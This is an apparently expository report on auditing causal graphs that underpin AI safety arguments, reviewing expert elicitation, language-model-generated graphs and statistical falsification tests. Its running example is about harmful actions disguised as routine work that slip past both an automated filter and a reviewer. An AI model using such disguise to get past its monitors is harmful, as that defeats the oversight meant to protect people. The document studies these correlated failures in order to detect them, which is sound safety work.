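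For that question, the research team and the participants together named 15 common causes of the intervention and the outcome. Both named seven of them, including the patient's age, income and state of health. Only the research team named another six, such as the doctor's clinical experience and the number of patients per provider. Only the participants named the other two, which were how well the patient speaks English and how comfortable the patient is with digital technology. The participants therefore missed at least 40% of the common causes, and the research team missed at least 13%.

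Those are minimum rates, because nobody knows what both groups missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and checking what share of a second catch is marked, and the same method gives a rough answer here. The research team named seven of the participants' nine common causes, or 78%. If the 13 it named are also 78% of all the common causes, there are about 17 in total, and two are on neither list.

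The calculation assumes that the two groups' omissions are independent, which is doubtful. Almost everybody thinks of age and income, and a cause that is hard for one group to think of is hard for the other, just as different programs fail on the same difficult inputs. The true number of missing causes is therefore probably higher than the estimate.

The participants had two half-hour sessions, while the researchers had searched five academic databases, so it would be unfair to conclude that the participants knew less. They also named two good causes that the research team, relying on published studies, had overlooked. Rodrigues and colleagues put all 15 into the final graph, which seems the sensible response to this kind of disagreement.

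The experts spent the least time discussing the missing arrows, which are the most informative assumptions about the system. The organisers had planned to start with every possible arrow and ask the participants which ones they could rule out. Instead, the discussion focused on finding common causes, and the research team had to complete the arrows afterwards and circulate the graphs by email.

De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues (2025), in *Building causal models in pain research*, used a similar procedure to graph how mental abilities such as planning affect chronic pain. They built separate graphs from the views of eight researchers, the experience of seven people with chronic pain, and published studies. The researchers started with all the arrows that ran forward in time, removed the implausible ones, and kept any they were unsure about. The meeting with the people in pain also ran short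 of time, so its facilitators had to order the factors themselves. Safety engineers who follow the same procedure should allow much more than an afternoon for it.

### Experts against an algorithm

Researchers can also check an expert's graph against one that an algorithm learns from data. Anne Helby Petersen and colleagues did this for depression and heart disease in *Constructing Causal Life-Course Models* (2023), using records of Danish men born in 1953. Two experts drew a graph from theory and earlier studies. The algorithm began with a link between every pair of variables and deleted a link whenever the two variables looked independent once some set of the others was known. It also used the order of events in the men's lives, so it never drew an arrow from a later event to an earlier one.

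A later paper, *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2024), reports the counts. The data covered 3,145 men and 22 variables, which form 231 pairs. The experts drew 30 links, and the researchers adjusted the algorithm to draw 30 as well. The two graphs shared only ten links. Each had 20 links that the other lacked, and 181 pairs had no link in either.

Ten out of 30 may sound poor, but random guessing would have done worse. If 30 links fall at random among 231 pairs, the expected number that match the experts' 30 is

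30 × 30 / 231 ≈ 3.9,

and the chance of ten or more matches is about 0.002. The experts and the algorithm had evidently both picked up something real. They also never contradicted each other about the direction of a shared link, although the order of events would have settled many of those directions anyway.

Agreement about missing links was much higher but less informative. Of the 201 pairs that the algorithm left unlinked, the experts also left 181 (90%) unlinked. Random guessing would have given 87%, because most pairs in both graphs have no link. An expert could therefore claim to be right about 90% of missing links while doing barely better than chance. The share of real influences that the expert leaves out is more useful for a safety argument.

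When the true graph has many links, most links drawn at random will be correct. Petersen gives an example with five variables, where the true graph has eight of the ten possible links. In a random graph with seven links, six are typically correct, or 86%. In general, the expected share of correct links under random guessing equals the share of all pairs that are truly linked. Readers therefore can't interpret an accuracy figure for experts' arrows without knowing how dense the true graph is.

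Disagreement with an algorithm also doesn't prove the experts wrong. Bang, Witte and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure*, explain that these algorithms run a long series of statistical tests, and one early error can lead to others. With limited data, the algorithm may delete a weak but real link.

The Danish researchers looked again at the links that only the algorithm had drawn and judged most of them plausible, so the experts' graph probably left out real influences. The algorithm was also especially good at finding the links the experts were most confident about, so their confidence seems somewhat informative.

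If "most" means at least 11 of the 20, and those links and the experts' own 30 are all real, then there are at least 41 real links and the experts missed at least 27% of them. But an expert calling a link plausible is weak evidence that it is real, because a specialist can usually think of some reason why one aspect of a person's life might affect another, especially after hearing that an algorithm has found a connection. A better test would mix the algorithm's links with randomly chosen ones and ask experts to judge them without knowing which were which.

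Didelez adds that doing better than random guessing shows only that a graph fits the data statistically. Finding out whether its arrows are causal takes an intervention or something close to one, such as a natural experiment.

### What published graphs rest on

Auditors of a world model would probably start from other people's published graphs. In medicine, researchers use causal graphs to decide which variables to adjust for, but they often give little support for these graphs.

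Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. For 50 of them (about 70%), the accompanying article gave no basis for the arrows. For 11 it cited published evidence, and for the other 11 it mentioned evidence without citing any. Articles reported expert involvement for only 11 of the 72 graphs (15%), though some researchers may have consulted experts without saying so.

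More than half of the graphs (39 of 72) also didn't match the analysis that the researchers ran. In 19 cases the researchers didn't adjust for all the common causes in their graph, mostly because they lacked the data. In 23 cases they adjusted for variables that the graph gave no reason to adjust for, and seven of those analyses included variables that weren't in the graph. A safety case could go wrong in the same way if its diagram showed a common cause of two failures but its calculation multiplied their rates as if they were independent.

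An earlier and broader review, *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020), found even less support for individual arrows. It identified 234 health research articles that reported using causal graphs, of which 144 made a graph available. Only eight of the 144 cited any evidence for an arrow. None of the articles reported checking whether the graph was compatible with the data.

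The typical graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows, and the median graph contained 46% of the arrows it could have had. Each missing arrow is an assumption that one variable has exactly zero direct influence on another, so a graph with 12 variables and 29 arrows involves 37 such assumptions. Only four of the 144 graphs included every possible arrow. Only 37% showed any unobserved variable, although hidden common causes are a constant worry in this kind of research.

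These reviews measure how people report graphs, not how accurate the graphs are. An arrow without a citation may be correct, and in medicine many are probably common knowledge. But Bang and colleagues note that analysts typically don't ask whether the expert knowledge behind a graph is correct or fits the data, and warn of confirmation bias. If medical researchers, who have decades of evidence and strict journals, rarely justify the arrows they leave out, developers of new AI systems are unlikely to do so unless required.

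### How people judge independence

Psychologists have tested whether people respect the independence that a causal graph implies. In the typical experiment, participants learn a small graph and then estimate probabilities from it. Once they know that a common cause is present, learning that one of its effects has occurred should not change their estimate for another effect. In the studies that Rottman and Hastie reviewed in 2014, participants often raised that estimate anyway. They also tended to adjust too little when they learned that another cause was present. In the wet pavement example, they would lower their estimate that the sprinkler had been on by less than they should after learning that it had rained.

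In 2013, Park and Sloman suggested a reason why people break the independence rule. Their participants mostly broke it when they thought the cause produced both effects through the same mechanism, and largely kept to it when the mechanisms were different. If one mechanism produces both effects and may or may not be working, then one effect is evidence about the other even when the cause is known. The participants may therefore have been reasoning sensibly from a fuller graph than the one the experimenter gave them.

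The tendency to see too much dependence is mildly good news for safety arguments, because it is the cautious mistake. It also suggests that an organiser could do better by asking experts how the filter's failures and the reviewer's failures each come about, and whether they share any step, than by asking whether the failures are independent. But the participants in such experiments are mostly not specialists, and they reason about a graph they are given. People who notice a shared mechanism when they hear about two effects may still not think of it when they have to draw the graph themselves.

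### Which questions experts can answer

Experts may also have a good deal of causal knowledge that doesn't fit into single arrows. In Didelez's experience, they often know that A causes Z but not whether the effect is direct, partly because the studies they have read may have used a different set of variables. Didelez also finds that people tend to overlook missing arrows and missing variables.

A study of heart failure supports asking experts simpler questions. In *Incorporating expert knowledge when learning Bayesian network structure*, Flores, Nicholson and colleagues (2011) used a program that learns a Bayesian network from data and can take expert advice. The advice can be a complete graph, a direct arrow, a direct link of unknown direction, an indirect influence, an order in time or a correlation, and each statement can have a confidence level.

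The program did better with the simplest advice, which sorted the variables into groups by time, than with detailed statements about causes or no advice at all. This was one case study, and because nobody knows the true graph, the researchers could judge the learned networks only by how sensible they looked and how they compared with one another. The result does fit Bang and colleagues' view that information about the order of events is usually unambiguous and correct.

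Knowing the order of events would settle some of the arrows in the three-barrier example. The filter decides before the reviewer, so the reviewer's decision on an action can't influence the filter's decision on it. But the order doesn't show whether the filter's decision influences the reviewer, or whether a disguised action gets past both. A safety argument needs experts most on these questions, where the evidence that they answer well is weakest.

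### Accuracy that is assumed instead of measured

Anyone who combines experts' graphs with data has to decide how far to trust the experts. Amirkhani, Rahmati and colleagues (2016), in *Exploiting Experts' Knowledge for Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks*, write that most earlier methods assumed a completely reliable expert. Letting an expert attach 90% confidence to an arrow is an improvement, but the figure is useful only if about 90% of such arrows are real, and people have seldom checked this.

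Amirkhani and colleagues describe an expert's accuracy with three probabilities: drawing an existing arrow correctly, drawing it backwards, and leaving out an arrow that doesn't exist. In their illustrative example these are 60%, 10% and 80%, so the expert misses the remaining 30% of existing arrows. The three probabilities describe accuracy better than a single error rate.

If 150 of the 1,225 pairs in the 50-variable graph discussed earlier really have an arrow, an expert with this accuracy would draw 90 of those arrows correctly, reverse 15 and leave out 45. The expert would also draw 215 arrows that don't exist and correctly leave 860 pairs empty. Of the 905 pairs without an arrow in the expert's graph, 95% would be correct. An auditor who checked a random sample of these pairs might be impressed, even though the graph would lack 45 real influences, any of which could cause two safeguards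 to fail together.

The method does not require the experts' accuracy in advance. One version estimates it for each expert, and another averages over the possible values when a good estimate isn't available. Amirkhani and colleagues report that experts' opinions improve the learned graph as long as the method accounts for their accuracy.

However, the calculation assumes that, given the true graph, experts make mistakes independently. In the example, an expert leaves a pair empty 80% of the time if there is no arrow and 30% of the time if there is one, so one expert's omission multiplies the odds against the arrow by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If three experts all leave it out, the method applies this factor three times, multiplying the odds by about 19. But if the three trained in the same field and share a blind spot, the second and third omissions add almost no evidence, and the right factor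 is still close to 2.7.

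## Whether language models can supply or check the structure

Experts need a lot of time to audit a large causal graph, whereas a language model can assess every pair of variables quickly. Researchers have therefore asked models which arrows to draw, either in place of human experts or as a second opinion. The first use requires evidence that the model is accurate. The second requires evidence that it catches what the experts missed, which a mediocre model might do even if an excellent one does not.

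### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask, for each pair of variables, whether one causes the other. *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can produce a wrong graph even if the expert knows everything. If smoking causes respiratory disease only by damaging the lungs, a perfect expert would still say that smoking causes respiratory disease, and the modeller would draw an arrow between the two that doesn't belong in a graph containing lung damage. The procedure adds a false arrow for every purely indirect effect, so a chain of ten variables would get 36 false arrows in addition to its nine real ones.

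For a safety argument, adding extra arrows is at least more cautious than leaving arrows out. But real models also give answers that contradict each other. GPT-4's pairwise answers about Child, a textbook network of 20 variables, contained more than 10,000 loops.

Vashishtha and colleagues suggest asking only for the causal order. Smoking comes before lung damage, which comes before respiratory disease, whatever other variables are in the graph. Their method asks about three variables at a time, forbids loops among the three, and takes a majority vote on each pair. GPT-3.5 used it to produce an order for Child that conflicted with only one real arrow. The models are old now, but the reasoning about direct and indirect effects applies to any expert. However, as with the order of events in the three-barrier example, a causal order doesn't identify the missing arrows.

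A third method, used in *Step-by-Step Causality* (Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues, 2026), is to prompt one model to play several experts, such as a statistician and a specialist in interventions, and count their votes on a series of yes-or-no questions. In the paper's example, the panel was first given only diet and weight. It answered that diet affects weight (confidence 0.98) but that a hidden common cause probably links them as well (0.67). When exercise and basal metabolic rate were added, its confidence in a hidden common cause fell to 0.03. That seems too low, since an illness could change both what people eat and what they weigh.

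On graphs without any data, panels of small models made 31 to 41 errors per graph on average, compared with 52 to 62 for a single direct question. Ding and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If each of m experts is wrong with probability at most α, where α is below one half, and there are M questions, then

P(correct answer for a pair) ≥ 1 − M × exp(−2m(0.5 − α)²).

If experts are each wrong 30% of the time, a majority vote of 75 is enough to answer four questions all correctly with 99% probability. But the proof assumes that the experts make mistakes independently, and here all 75 would be the same model with different instructions. If the model has no information about some common cause, assigning it a different expert role won't help.

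An older experiment suggests that such panels do share mistakes. In *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024) tried panels of one to nine "experts", loosely modelled on Delphi. Panels of three or more did better than a single expert, but no size above one was clearly best. If the experts' errors had been independent, accuracy should have kept improving as the panels grew.

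The fourth method decides, for each pair of measurements, whether to trust the language model or the data. In *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts*, Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o a description of two measurements and ask which is more likely to cause the other. One pair is an abalone's height and the number of rings on its shell, which indicates its age. A statistical method answers the same question from the measured values alone. A third program learns from pairs with known answers how to choose, based on the description, whose answer to use.

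On a standard collection of such pairs, GPT-4o was right 75% of the time, and the three statistical methods were right 44%, 65% and 69% of the time. Combining one of these methods with GPT-4o or its smaller version gave 75% to 82%. The test set had only about 50 pairs, so the best combination got only three or four more pairs right than GPT-4o alone. Clivio and colleagues also acknowledge that language models have memorised this collection. The question never allows the answer that neither thing causes the other, so the experiment can't show whether a model recognises a missing arrow.

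### Textbook networks and unfamiliar ones

Memorisation affects much of the evidence, because researchers tend to test on the same few published networks. The best known is Asia, a teaching example with eight variables about the causes of shortness of breath. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 reproduced all of Asia's arrows from the network's name and a list of its variables. One of those variables is called "either" and has no medical meaning of its own, so medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the perfect score.

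For a fairer test, Srivastava and colleagues collected four graphs that experts had drawn and published after the major models finished training. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of drawn arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that were drawn, and reach 1 for a perfect graph. A popular way of querying a model scored 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows. Drawing 19 arrows at random would score about 0.17, so the model did much better than chance. Starting a statistical algorithm from the model's graph raised the score to 0.67.

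Even the 0.54 measures agreement with experts more than accuracy. Five specialists drew Alzheimer's graphs that differed substantially, and the reference graph kept every arrow that at least two of them had included. If all five overlooked an influence, a model that correctly included it would score lower.

Newer models still do better on some networks than on others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Ensemble Agent*, asked GPT-5.5 to draw eight graphs directly. They also combined it with six statistical algorithms that vote on each link. When a vote is close, GPT-5.5 judges how well each algorithm suits the data and adjusts the weights of their votes. The table shows the errors on a scale where 0 is perfect. The first five networks are textbook examples with simulated data, and the last three use real data.

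| Network | GPT-5.5 draws the graph | Algorithms with equal votes | GPT-5.5 as referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.117 | 0.147 | 0.049 |
| Asia | 0.000 | 0.281 | 0.093 |
| Child | 0.665 | 0.260 | 0.140 |
| Insurance | 0.356 | 0.300 | 0.207 |
| Sachs | 0.441 | 0.456 | 0.169 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.156 | 0.219 | 0.125 |
| Arctic sea ice | 0.448 | 0.469 | 0.427 |
| Sangiovese | 0.471 | 0.412 | 0.373 |

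Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 had been trained on the Asia graph, but it did worst of all on Child, which is also well known. It did well on the Alzheimer's graph, perhaps because newer models are better at medicine. But that graph has been public since 2024 and may now be in the training data, so a test of this kind is useful only for a short time.

The referee beat equal voting on every network and beat direct drawing on all but Asia. Li and colleagues argue that this role reduces the problem of memorisation, because the model never draws an arrow itself. But the model still sees the variables' names and which algorithms support each link, so if it had memorised a network, it could favour the algorithms that matched that network. Refereeing cut the error by 31% to 67% on the textbook networks and by 43% on the Alzheimer's graph, but by only about 9% on the other two. Memorisation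 could explain this pattern, although the real data may simply be harder. For example, the Arctic graph contains loops that the method can't represent.

Some evidence, however, suggests that models can do more than recite famous causal graphs. *DMCD* (2026) describes a method that combines a language model with statistics, and its tests found no sign that the model could recall the benchmark papers or their graphs. *IGDA* (2025) used a brain graph published in July 2024 with a Llama model whose training had ended in 2023, and its methods still performed well. Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, avoid published graphs by assembling random ones from a database of causal relations, and their combined method remained competitive with existing methods. The models may still be recalling individual facts from the scientific literature, which helps someone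 building a graph but makes the model a less independent check on the people who wrote that literature.

These overall scores also don't separate the false arrows a model adds from the real ones it misses. Babakov and colleagues counted the two errors separately on ten networks that GPT-4 did not seem to have memorised. Summed across the ten networks, their figures show that a panel of GPT-4 "experts" drew about 40 false arrows and missed about 400 of the 458 real ones. On a network about urinary infections in children, it missed 102 of 107. The instructions told the panel to focus on significant relations, which must account for some of the omissions, and today's models would surely do better. But a safety argument needs separate counts of both errors for current models on unfamiliar systems.

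### World models written from a description

A safety guarantee may need a world model that covers more than a causal graph does, including who can act and what each action may lead to. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested whether five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, can write such a world model from a plain English description. Each language model had to list the players, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probabilities of the results, and what each player can observe.

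The researchers had written reference answers for nine simple games. Of 135 generated world models, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference, and the mean F1 score was 0.37. A verifier could work with nearly all of these world models, but its proofs would often be about a different game from the one intended.

The score is harsh because it penalises a world model for describing the same game in finer detail. One of the test models that the researchers wrote by hand scored only 0.68. The researchers also switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning for the games. Still, some of the differences were errors. In a bidding game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the task had explicitly ruled out, so a planner using that world model would consider strategies that the game doesn't allow.

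In the games, the language models mostly erred by adding structure. In open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five models mostly erred by leaving it out. These four included only 21% to 38% of the expected structure, although most of what they included was justified. Real deployments look more like the open-ended situations, and omissions are the more dangerous error there.

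Judging a world model is much harder when nobody has a reference answer. Djaffal and colleagues propose that people read only the description and label each feature as something the world model must, may or must not include. A world model would then lose marks for leaving out a required feature or adding a prohibited one, but not for its choices about optional features. Another language model would flag suspected errors, and the researchers would check its flags against the human labels.

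They have not yet carried this out. In the meantime they used an automatic checklist, but all 135 game models passed it, including the ones that differed from the reference, so it is little use for finding structural errors. They also examined the shape of each world model, such as how often it branches, but a model can be right or wrong whether its shape is unusual or ordinary.

### Whether a model is an independent check on experts

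A language model could offer a useful second opinion because it has learned from far more text than any expert can read. In the workshop on online consultation, for example, a model might well have suggested some of the common causes that the participants missed, since the research team found them in published studies. But a model that learned mainly from those studies could have missed the two common causes that only the participants named.

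How much this matters depends on how much the experts' and the model's omissions overlap. Suppose experts overlook 15% of the real dependencies in a system and a model overlooks 20%. If their omissions are independent, 3% of the dependencies escape both. If the model overlooks 80% of those the experts overlook, 12% escape both, and the model's check adds little. The model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so measuring it more carefully won't distinguish them.

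The evidence on overlap is indirect. If a model has memorised a textbook network, its agreement with the experts who drew it is not independent evidence. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery* (Tench and Demeester, 2026) cites earlier research in which both people and language models mistook correlation for causation. Clivio and colleagues say that assuming experts err independently is often unrealistic, because experts tend to struggle with particular subjects. The multiple-choice studies found that language models also share mistakes with one another, and all five models in Djaffal and colleagues' tests did badly on the same games. That may be because those games can reasonably be modelled in several ways, or because the language models all missed the same features.

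None of these studies compares what models leave out with what human experts leave out. Most couldn't, because they give the model a complete list of variables and ask only which ones cause which. Researchers could test this directly by having experts and a model separately list the causes of failure in a system, then counting how many of the causes investigators later found were on neither list.

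Without such a test, it seems wise to consider the links a model suggests but not to treat the lack of a suggestion as evidence that no link exists. Recent methods mostly do the reverse and limit new suggestions. Li and Russo use the model only to set the direction of links that the data support, Tench and Demeester consult an expert only about links that an algorithm has already found, and Li and colleagues' referee can't propose new ones. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) would keep models out of the decision entirely. These restrictions make sense in science, where a false link is a false discovery. In a safety argument, a missing link does more harm than a false suggestion, which an expert only has to spend time rejecting. If a model suggests that an action resembling routine work could fool both the filter and the reviewer, engineers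 can test that. If it suggests nothing, they have learned very little about whether the barriers are independent.

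## Whether data can expose a wrong structure

Engineers can use data to check a causal graph from an expert or a language model. A graph with missing arrows implies predictions about the data, and some wrong graphs imply predictions that are false.

### What a missing arrow predicts

If two variables have no arrow between them and share no hidden common cause, the earlier one should not help us predict the later one once we know the later one's parents. Each missing arrow therefore implies a conditional independence that we can check. The typical graph in Tennant and colleagues' review has 37 missing arrows, so it allows 37 such checks.

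The earlier example includes the variables C (a harmful action looks like routine work), F (the filter passes it) and R (the reviewer approves it). An expert draws arrows from C to F and from C to R, but none between F and R. To check this, the developer has both the filter and the reviewer judge 1,000 disguised harmful actions and 1,000 plain ones, and the reviewer also sees the actions that the filter blocks. The filter passes 200 of the disguised actions and 20 of the plain ones. The reviewer approves 300 of the disguised actions and 40 of the plain ones.

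If the graph is right, the reviewer should approve about 30% of the disguised actions whether or not the filter passed them, or about 60 of the 200 that the filter passed. Suppose the reviewer actually approved 120 of those 200. That is 60%, compared with only 22.5% of the disguised actions the filter blocked (180 of 800), so the prediction fails. Either the filter's verdict influences the reviewer, or the two share some other weakness that isn't in the graph.

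The check works only if the developer checks the disguised and plain actions separately. The reviewer approves 17% of all 2,000 actions, but about 28% of the actions the filter passed, even if the graph is right, because most of those are disguised.

### Graphs that make the same predictions

Some different graphs imply exactly the same independences, so no test of independence can separate them. Suppose a team records how strict its filter is each week (S), how heavy the reviewers' workload is (W) and how many mistakes they make (M). One expert thinks that a strict filter refers more actions to the reviewers, who get tired and make mistakes, so the graph is S → W → M. Another thinks that managers loosen the filter when the workload is high, so the graph is S ← W → M. The two factorisations are

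P(S) × P(W | S) × P(M | W) and P(W) × P(S | W) × P(M | W).

P(S) × P(W | S) equals P(W) × P(S | W), because both are the probability of S and W together. Under either graph, strictness and mistakes are independent given the workload. But loosening the filter would reduce the reviewers' mistakes if the first expert is right, and have no effect on them if the second is right.

Data could rule out both graphs in favour of S → W ← M, in which mistakes create extra work. Strictness and mistakes would then be independent overall but dependent given the workload, like the rain and the sprinkler. Graphs that imply the same independences belong to one Markov equivalence class (Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes, 2024, *Choosing DAG Models Using Markov and Minimal Edge Count*). They link the same pairs of variables and differ only in the direction of some arrows.

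Including every doubtful arrow makes a wrong graph harder to detect, because each extra arrow removes a way to check the graph against data. If an expert draws an arrow from the filter to the reviewer when their shared mistakes actually come from a hidden common cause, the data will still fit the graph.

Data can also fail to reveal a real dependence. For example, the same actions might be hard for both the reviewer and the filter to judge, but the reviewer might take extra care over anything the filter scored as borderline, so the two effects nearly cancel. Ramsey and colleagues note that exact cancellation should almost never happen, but near-cancellation can, and a modest amount of data won't distinguish it from independence.

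### Why a count of violations misleads

In the example with three variables, C was either yes or no, but disguise is a matter of degree, which makes conditional independence much harder to test.

A test of independence is valid at the 5% level if it raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data, as long as independence holds. Its power is the chance that it detects a dependence that does exist. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that if Z is continuous, a valid test of whether X and Y are independent given Z has no power at all. For any number of observations, and for every distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z,

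P(the test rejects independence) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted rate of false alarms. With α at 5%, such a test does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting whenever a twenty-sided die lands on one.

No two actions have exactly the same value of a continuous Z, so the analyst has to compare actions with similar values and assume that the small differences between them don't matter. But any pattern linking X and Y in the data might arise only because both depend on extremely small differences in Z. To rule this out, someone who knows the system has to supply an assumption about how X and Y vary with Z.

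The theorem doesn't apply if Z has only a few possible values, because the analyst can then run an ordinary test of independence within each group. But if the groups come from dividing a continuous variable, a test could reject a graph that has all the right arrows. Suppose half of the disguised actions are mildly disguised, with the filter missing 10% and the reviewer 15%, and the other half are heavily disguised, with the filter missing 30% and the reviewer 45%. The barriers fail independently within each half. Over all the disguised actions, the filter misses 20% and the reviewer 30%, so 6% would get past both if the barriers failed independently overall, but 7.5% do. The test picks up this difference because the record of C is too coarse to separate mild from heavy disguise. Rejecting the graph would still be a useful warning for a safety argument, since the extra joint failures are real.

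An analyst can also test conditional independence if they already know how X depends on Z. An experimenter can ensure this by setting X at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to tell the reviewer that the filter passed an action. Any difference in approvals is then an effect of what the reviewer was told.

For other cases, Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure. The analyst predicts X from Z, predicts Y from Z, and checks whether the two prediction errors tend to rise and fall together. The rate of false alarms stays under control if both predictions are good enough, which is a more familiar thing for statisticians to judge. But the measure can miss a dependence if the errors move together for some values of Z and in opposite directions for others.

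Ordinary independence, with nothing held fixed, can still be tested, and the original three-barrier graph predicts it for the failures of any two barriers. To test this for the filter and the reviewer, the developer can shuffle the reviewer's decisions among the actions many times and see how often the shuffled data contain as many joint failures as the real data.

Larger graphs usually need many conditional tests, and their false alarms add up. If a graph with 37 missing arrows is entirely correct and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, we should expect about two violations. The chance of at least one is

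1 − 0.95³⁷ ≈ 85%

if the tests are independent of one another. The true rate of false alarms may also be well above 5%. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, simulated data from known graphs and found that in some settings the tests rejected up to 20% of the independences that the true graph implied, even after standard corrections for running many tests. A count of violations therefore means little until we know how many to expect from a good graph.

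Ramsey and colleagues avoid the count by looking at all the p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing data at least as unusual as the actual data if independence holds. If all the graph's predictions are true and the tests work properly, the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an uneven spread counts against the graph. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which can't be taken for granted in a safety argument. Ramsey and colleagues then keep only the passing graphs with the fewest arrows. This makes sense in science, because a graph with every possible arrow always passes, but in a safety argument this step would discard the more cautious graphs.

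### Comparing a graph with shuffled copies of itself

Eulig and colleagues still count violations, but they compare the count with that of a random graph of the same shape.

1. List the independences that the graph implies.
2. Test each one on the data and count the violations.
3. Shuffle the names of the variables while leaving the arrows where they are, and count the violations again.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, and find the share of shuffled graphs with as few violations as the original or fewer.
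5. Find the share of shuffled graphs that imply the same independences as the original. If this is above 5%, the graph is too unspecific for the test to judge.
6. If the graph is specific enough, reject it when more than 5% of the shuffled graphs did at least as well.

Shuffling the names preserves the number of independences and the number of variables each independence test holds fixed. The shuffled graphs should therefore produce about as many false alarms as the original. The test also rejects the graph unless it does better than its shuffled copies. Eulig and colleagues regard even a graph that passes only as corroborated, not verified.

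The test doesn't work on the three-barrier graph, which has arrows from T, F and R into H. Four names can be shuffled in 24 ways, and six of those only rearrange T, F and R, which leaves the graph unchanged. So a quarter of the shuffled graphs imply the same independences as the original, well over the 5% limit. Adding the common cause C lowers the share to six in 120, which is exactly 5%. For small safety arguments, it is better to count joint failures directly.

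### Results on real data and simulated experts

Eulig and colleagues applied the test to three real datasets with widely accepted graphs. The table's last column gives the share of shuffled graphs that did at least as well as the accepted graph.

| Data | Variables | Arrows | Observations | Implied independences violated | Shuffled graphs that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 19 | 853 | 8% | 3% |
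| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 9 | 398 | 50% | about 0% |
| Delays in a cloud application | 39 | 40 | 432 | 22% | about 0% |

All three graphs passed. An analyst who rejected any graph with more than 5% violations would have rejected all of them.

Some of the violations may be genuine errors in the graphs rather than false alarms. In the cloud application, Eulig and colleagues took the diagram of which service calls which and reversed its arrows, since a slow service delays whatever is waiting for it. They treat the result as a working hypothesis about the true graph and suggest ways it could be wrong. A heavy workload on the shared machines could slow several services at once, or a service that is waiting for one slow service might skip its call to another, which would then speed up. The heavy workload would be the kind of common cause that matters for safeguards, and a graph that leaves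 it out can still beat every shuffled copy.

Eulig and colleagues simulated experts with partial knowledge to see whether the test catches bad graphs. One kind knew every arrow among some of the variables and placed the rest at random. The other started with the true graph, then added, removed and reversed arrows. On the real datasets, the test on average rejected graphs from experts who knew the arrows among 80% of the variables or fewer, and graphs with at least half as many mistakes as accepted arrows. On simulated data, with a stricter 1% threshold, it rejected graphs in every setting once the experts knew the arrows among 60% of the variables or fewer, or made at least 1.5 times as many mistakes as there were real arrows.

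These experts were computer programs, and the researchers decided how much each one knew. Eulig and colleagues report that experts often fail to beat random shuffling, but this result shows how the test responds to a chosen amount of error, not how often real experts make mistakes. The simulated mistakes were also random, whereas specialists who trained together may all omit the same thing. The comparisons of real experts with data described earlier are better evidence about the mistakes real experts make.

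In a safety case, small errors in a graph are also a bigger worry than very bad graphs. A graph of 50 variables may imply a thousand independences, and leaving out one arrow between two safeguards may make only a handful of them false. The graph would still do far better than its shuffled copies.

With few shuffles, the test's result can change from one run to the next. *Falsification of User-Given Directed Acyclic Graphs*, a worked example from the open-source project PyWhy, whose software includes the test, takes a true graph of five variables, removes a real arrow and adds a false one. The altered graph violates two of 11 implied independences. In a run with 20 random shuffles, 15% of the shuffled graphs had two or fewer violations, and the software rejected the altered graph. In a second run with the same graph and data, none did, and the altered graph passed. The software then correctly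 suggested removing the false arrow but didn't suggest restoring the missing one. In the same demonstration, the accepted protein graph also passed, although it violated 21 of 49 independences, or 43%, compared with 8% in the paper. More shuffles would make the result more stable, and running them is practical, since Eulig and colleagues ran 100 on a graph of 200 variables in less than an hour.

### Repairing a graph with an expert's help

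*Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery* (Ankan and Textor, 2025) divides the work of fixing a rejected graph between data and experts. The method tests the current graph for unnecessary and missing arrows between variables, and ranks the missing ones by how much each would improve the fit. An expert decides which way each new arrow should point, and the process repeats. This division seems sensible because data can show that two variables are related but often can't show the direction.

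In simulations, the method began to beat algorithms that used data alone once the expert got the direction right in at least two out of three cases. Guessing would get half right, so this is not a demanding standard. GPT-4o's 75% on the cause-and-effect pairs described earlier would be enough, although the model had memorised that collection. Ankan and Textor also built a working version with a language model as the expert, and an interface for human experts. The two-thirds figure comes from simulated data and may not apply to an unfamiliar AI system.

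The repairs consist of adding and removing arrows. If disguised actions fool both the filter and the reviewer, and no variable records the disguise, the method would detect that F and R are dependent, and the expert would have to choose the direction of an arrow between them. Either direction would misrepresent the causes, but the arrow would stop the developer from multiplying the two failure rates, which matters more for the safety calculation.

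Related methods try to make better use of an expert who is sometimes wrong. The method in *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) starts with probabilities over many possible graphs, asks the expert about individual pairs of variables, and updates the probabilities, treating each answer as noisy evidence. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) suggests asking the expert again after each decision about an arrow, so that the expert can correct earlier mistakes using what has been learned from the data.

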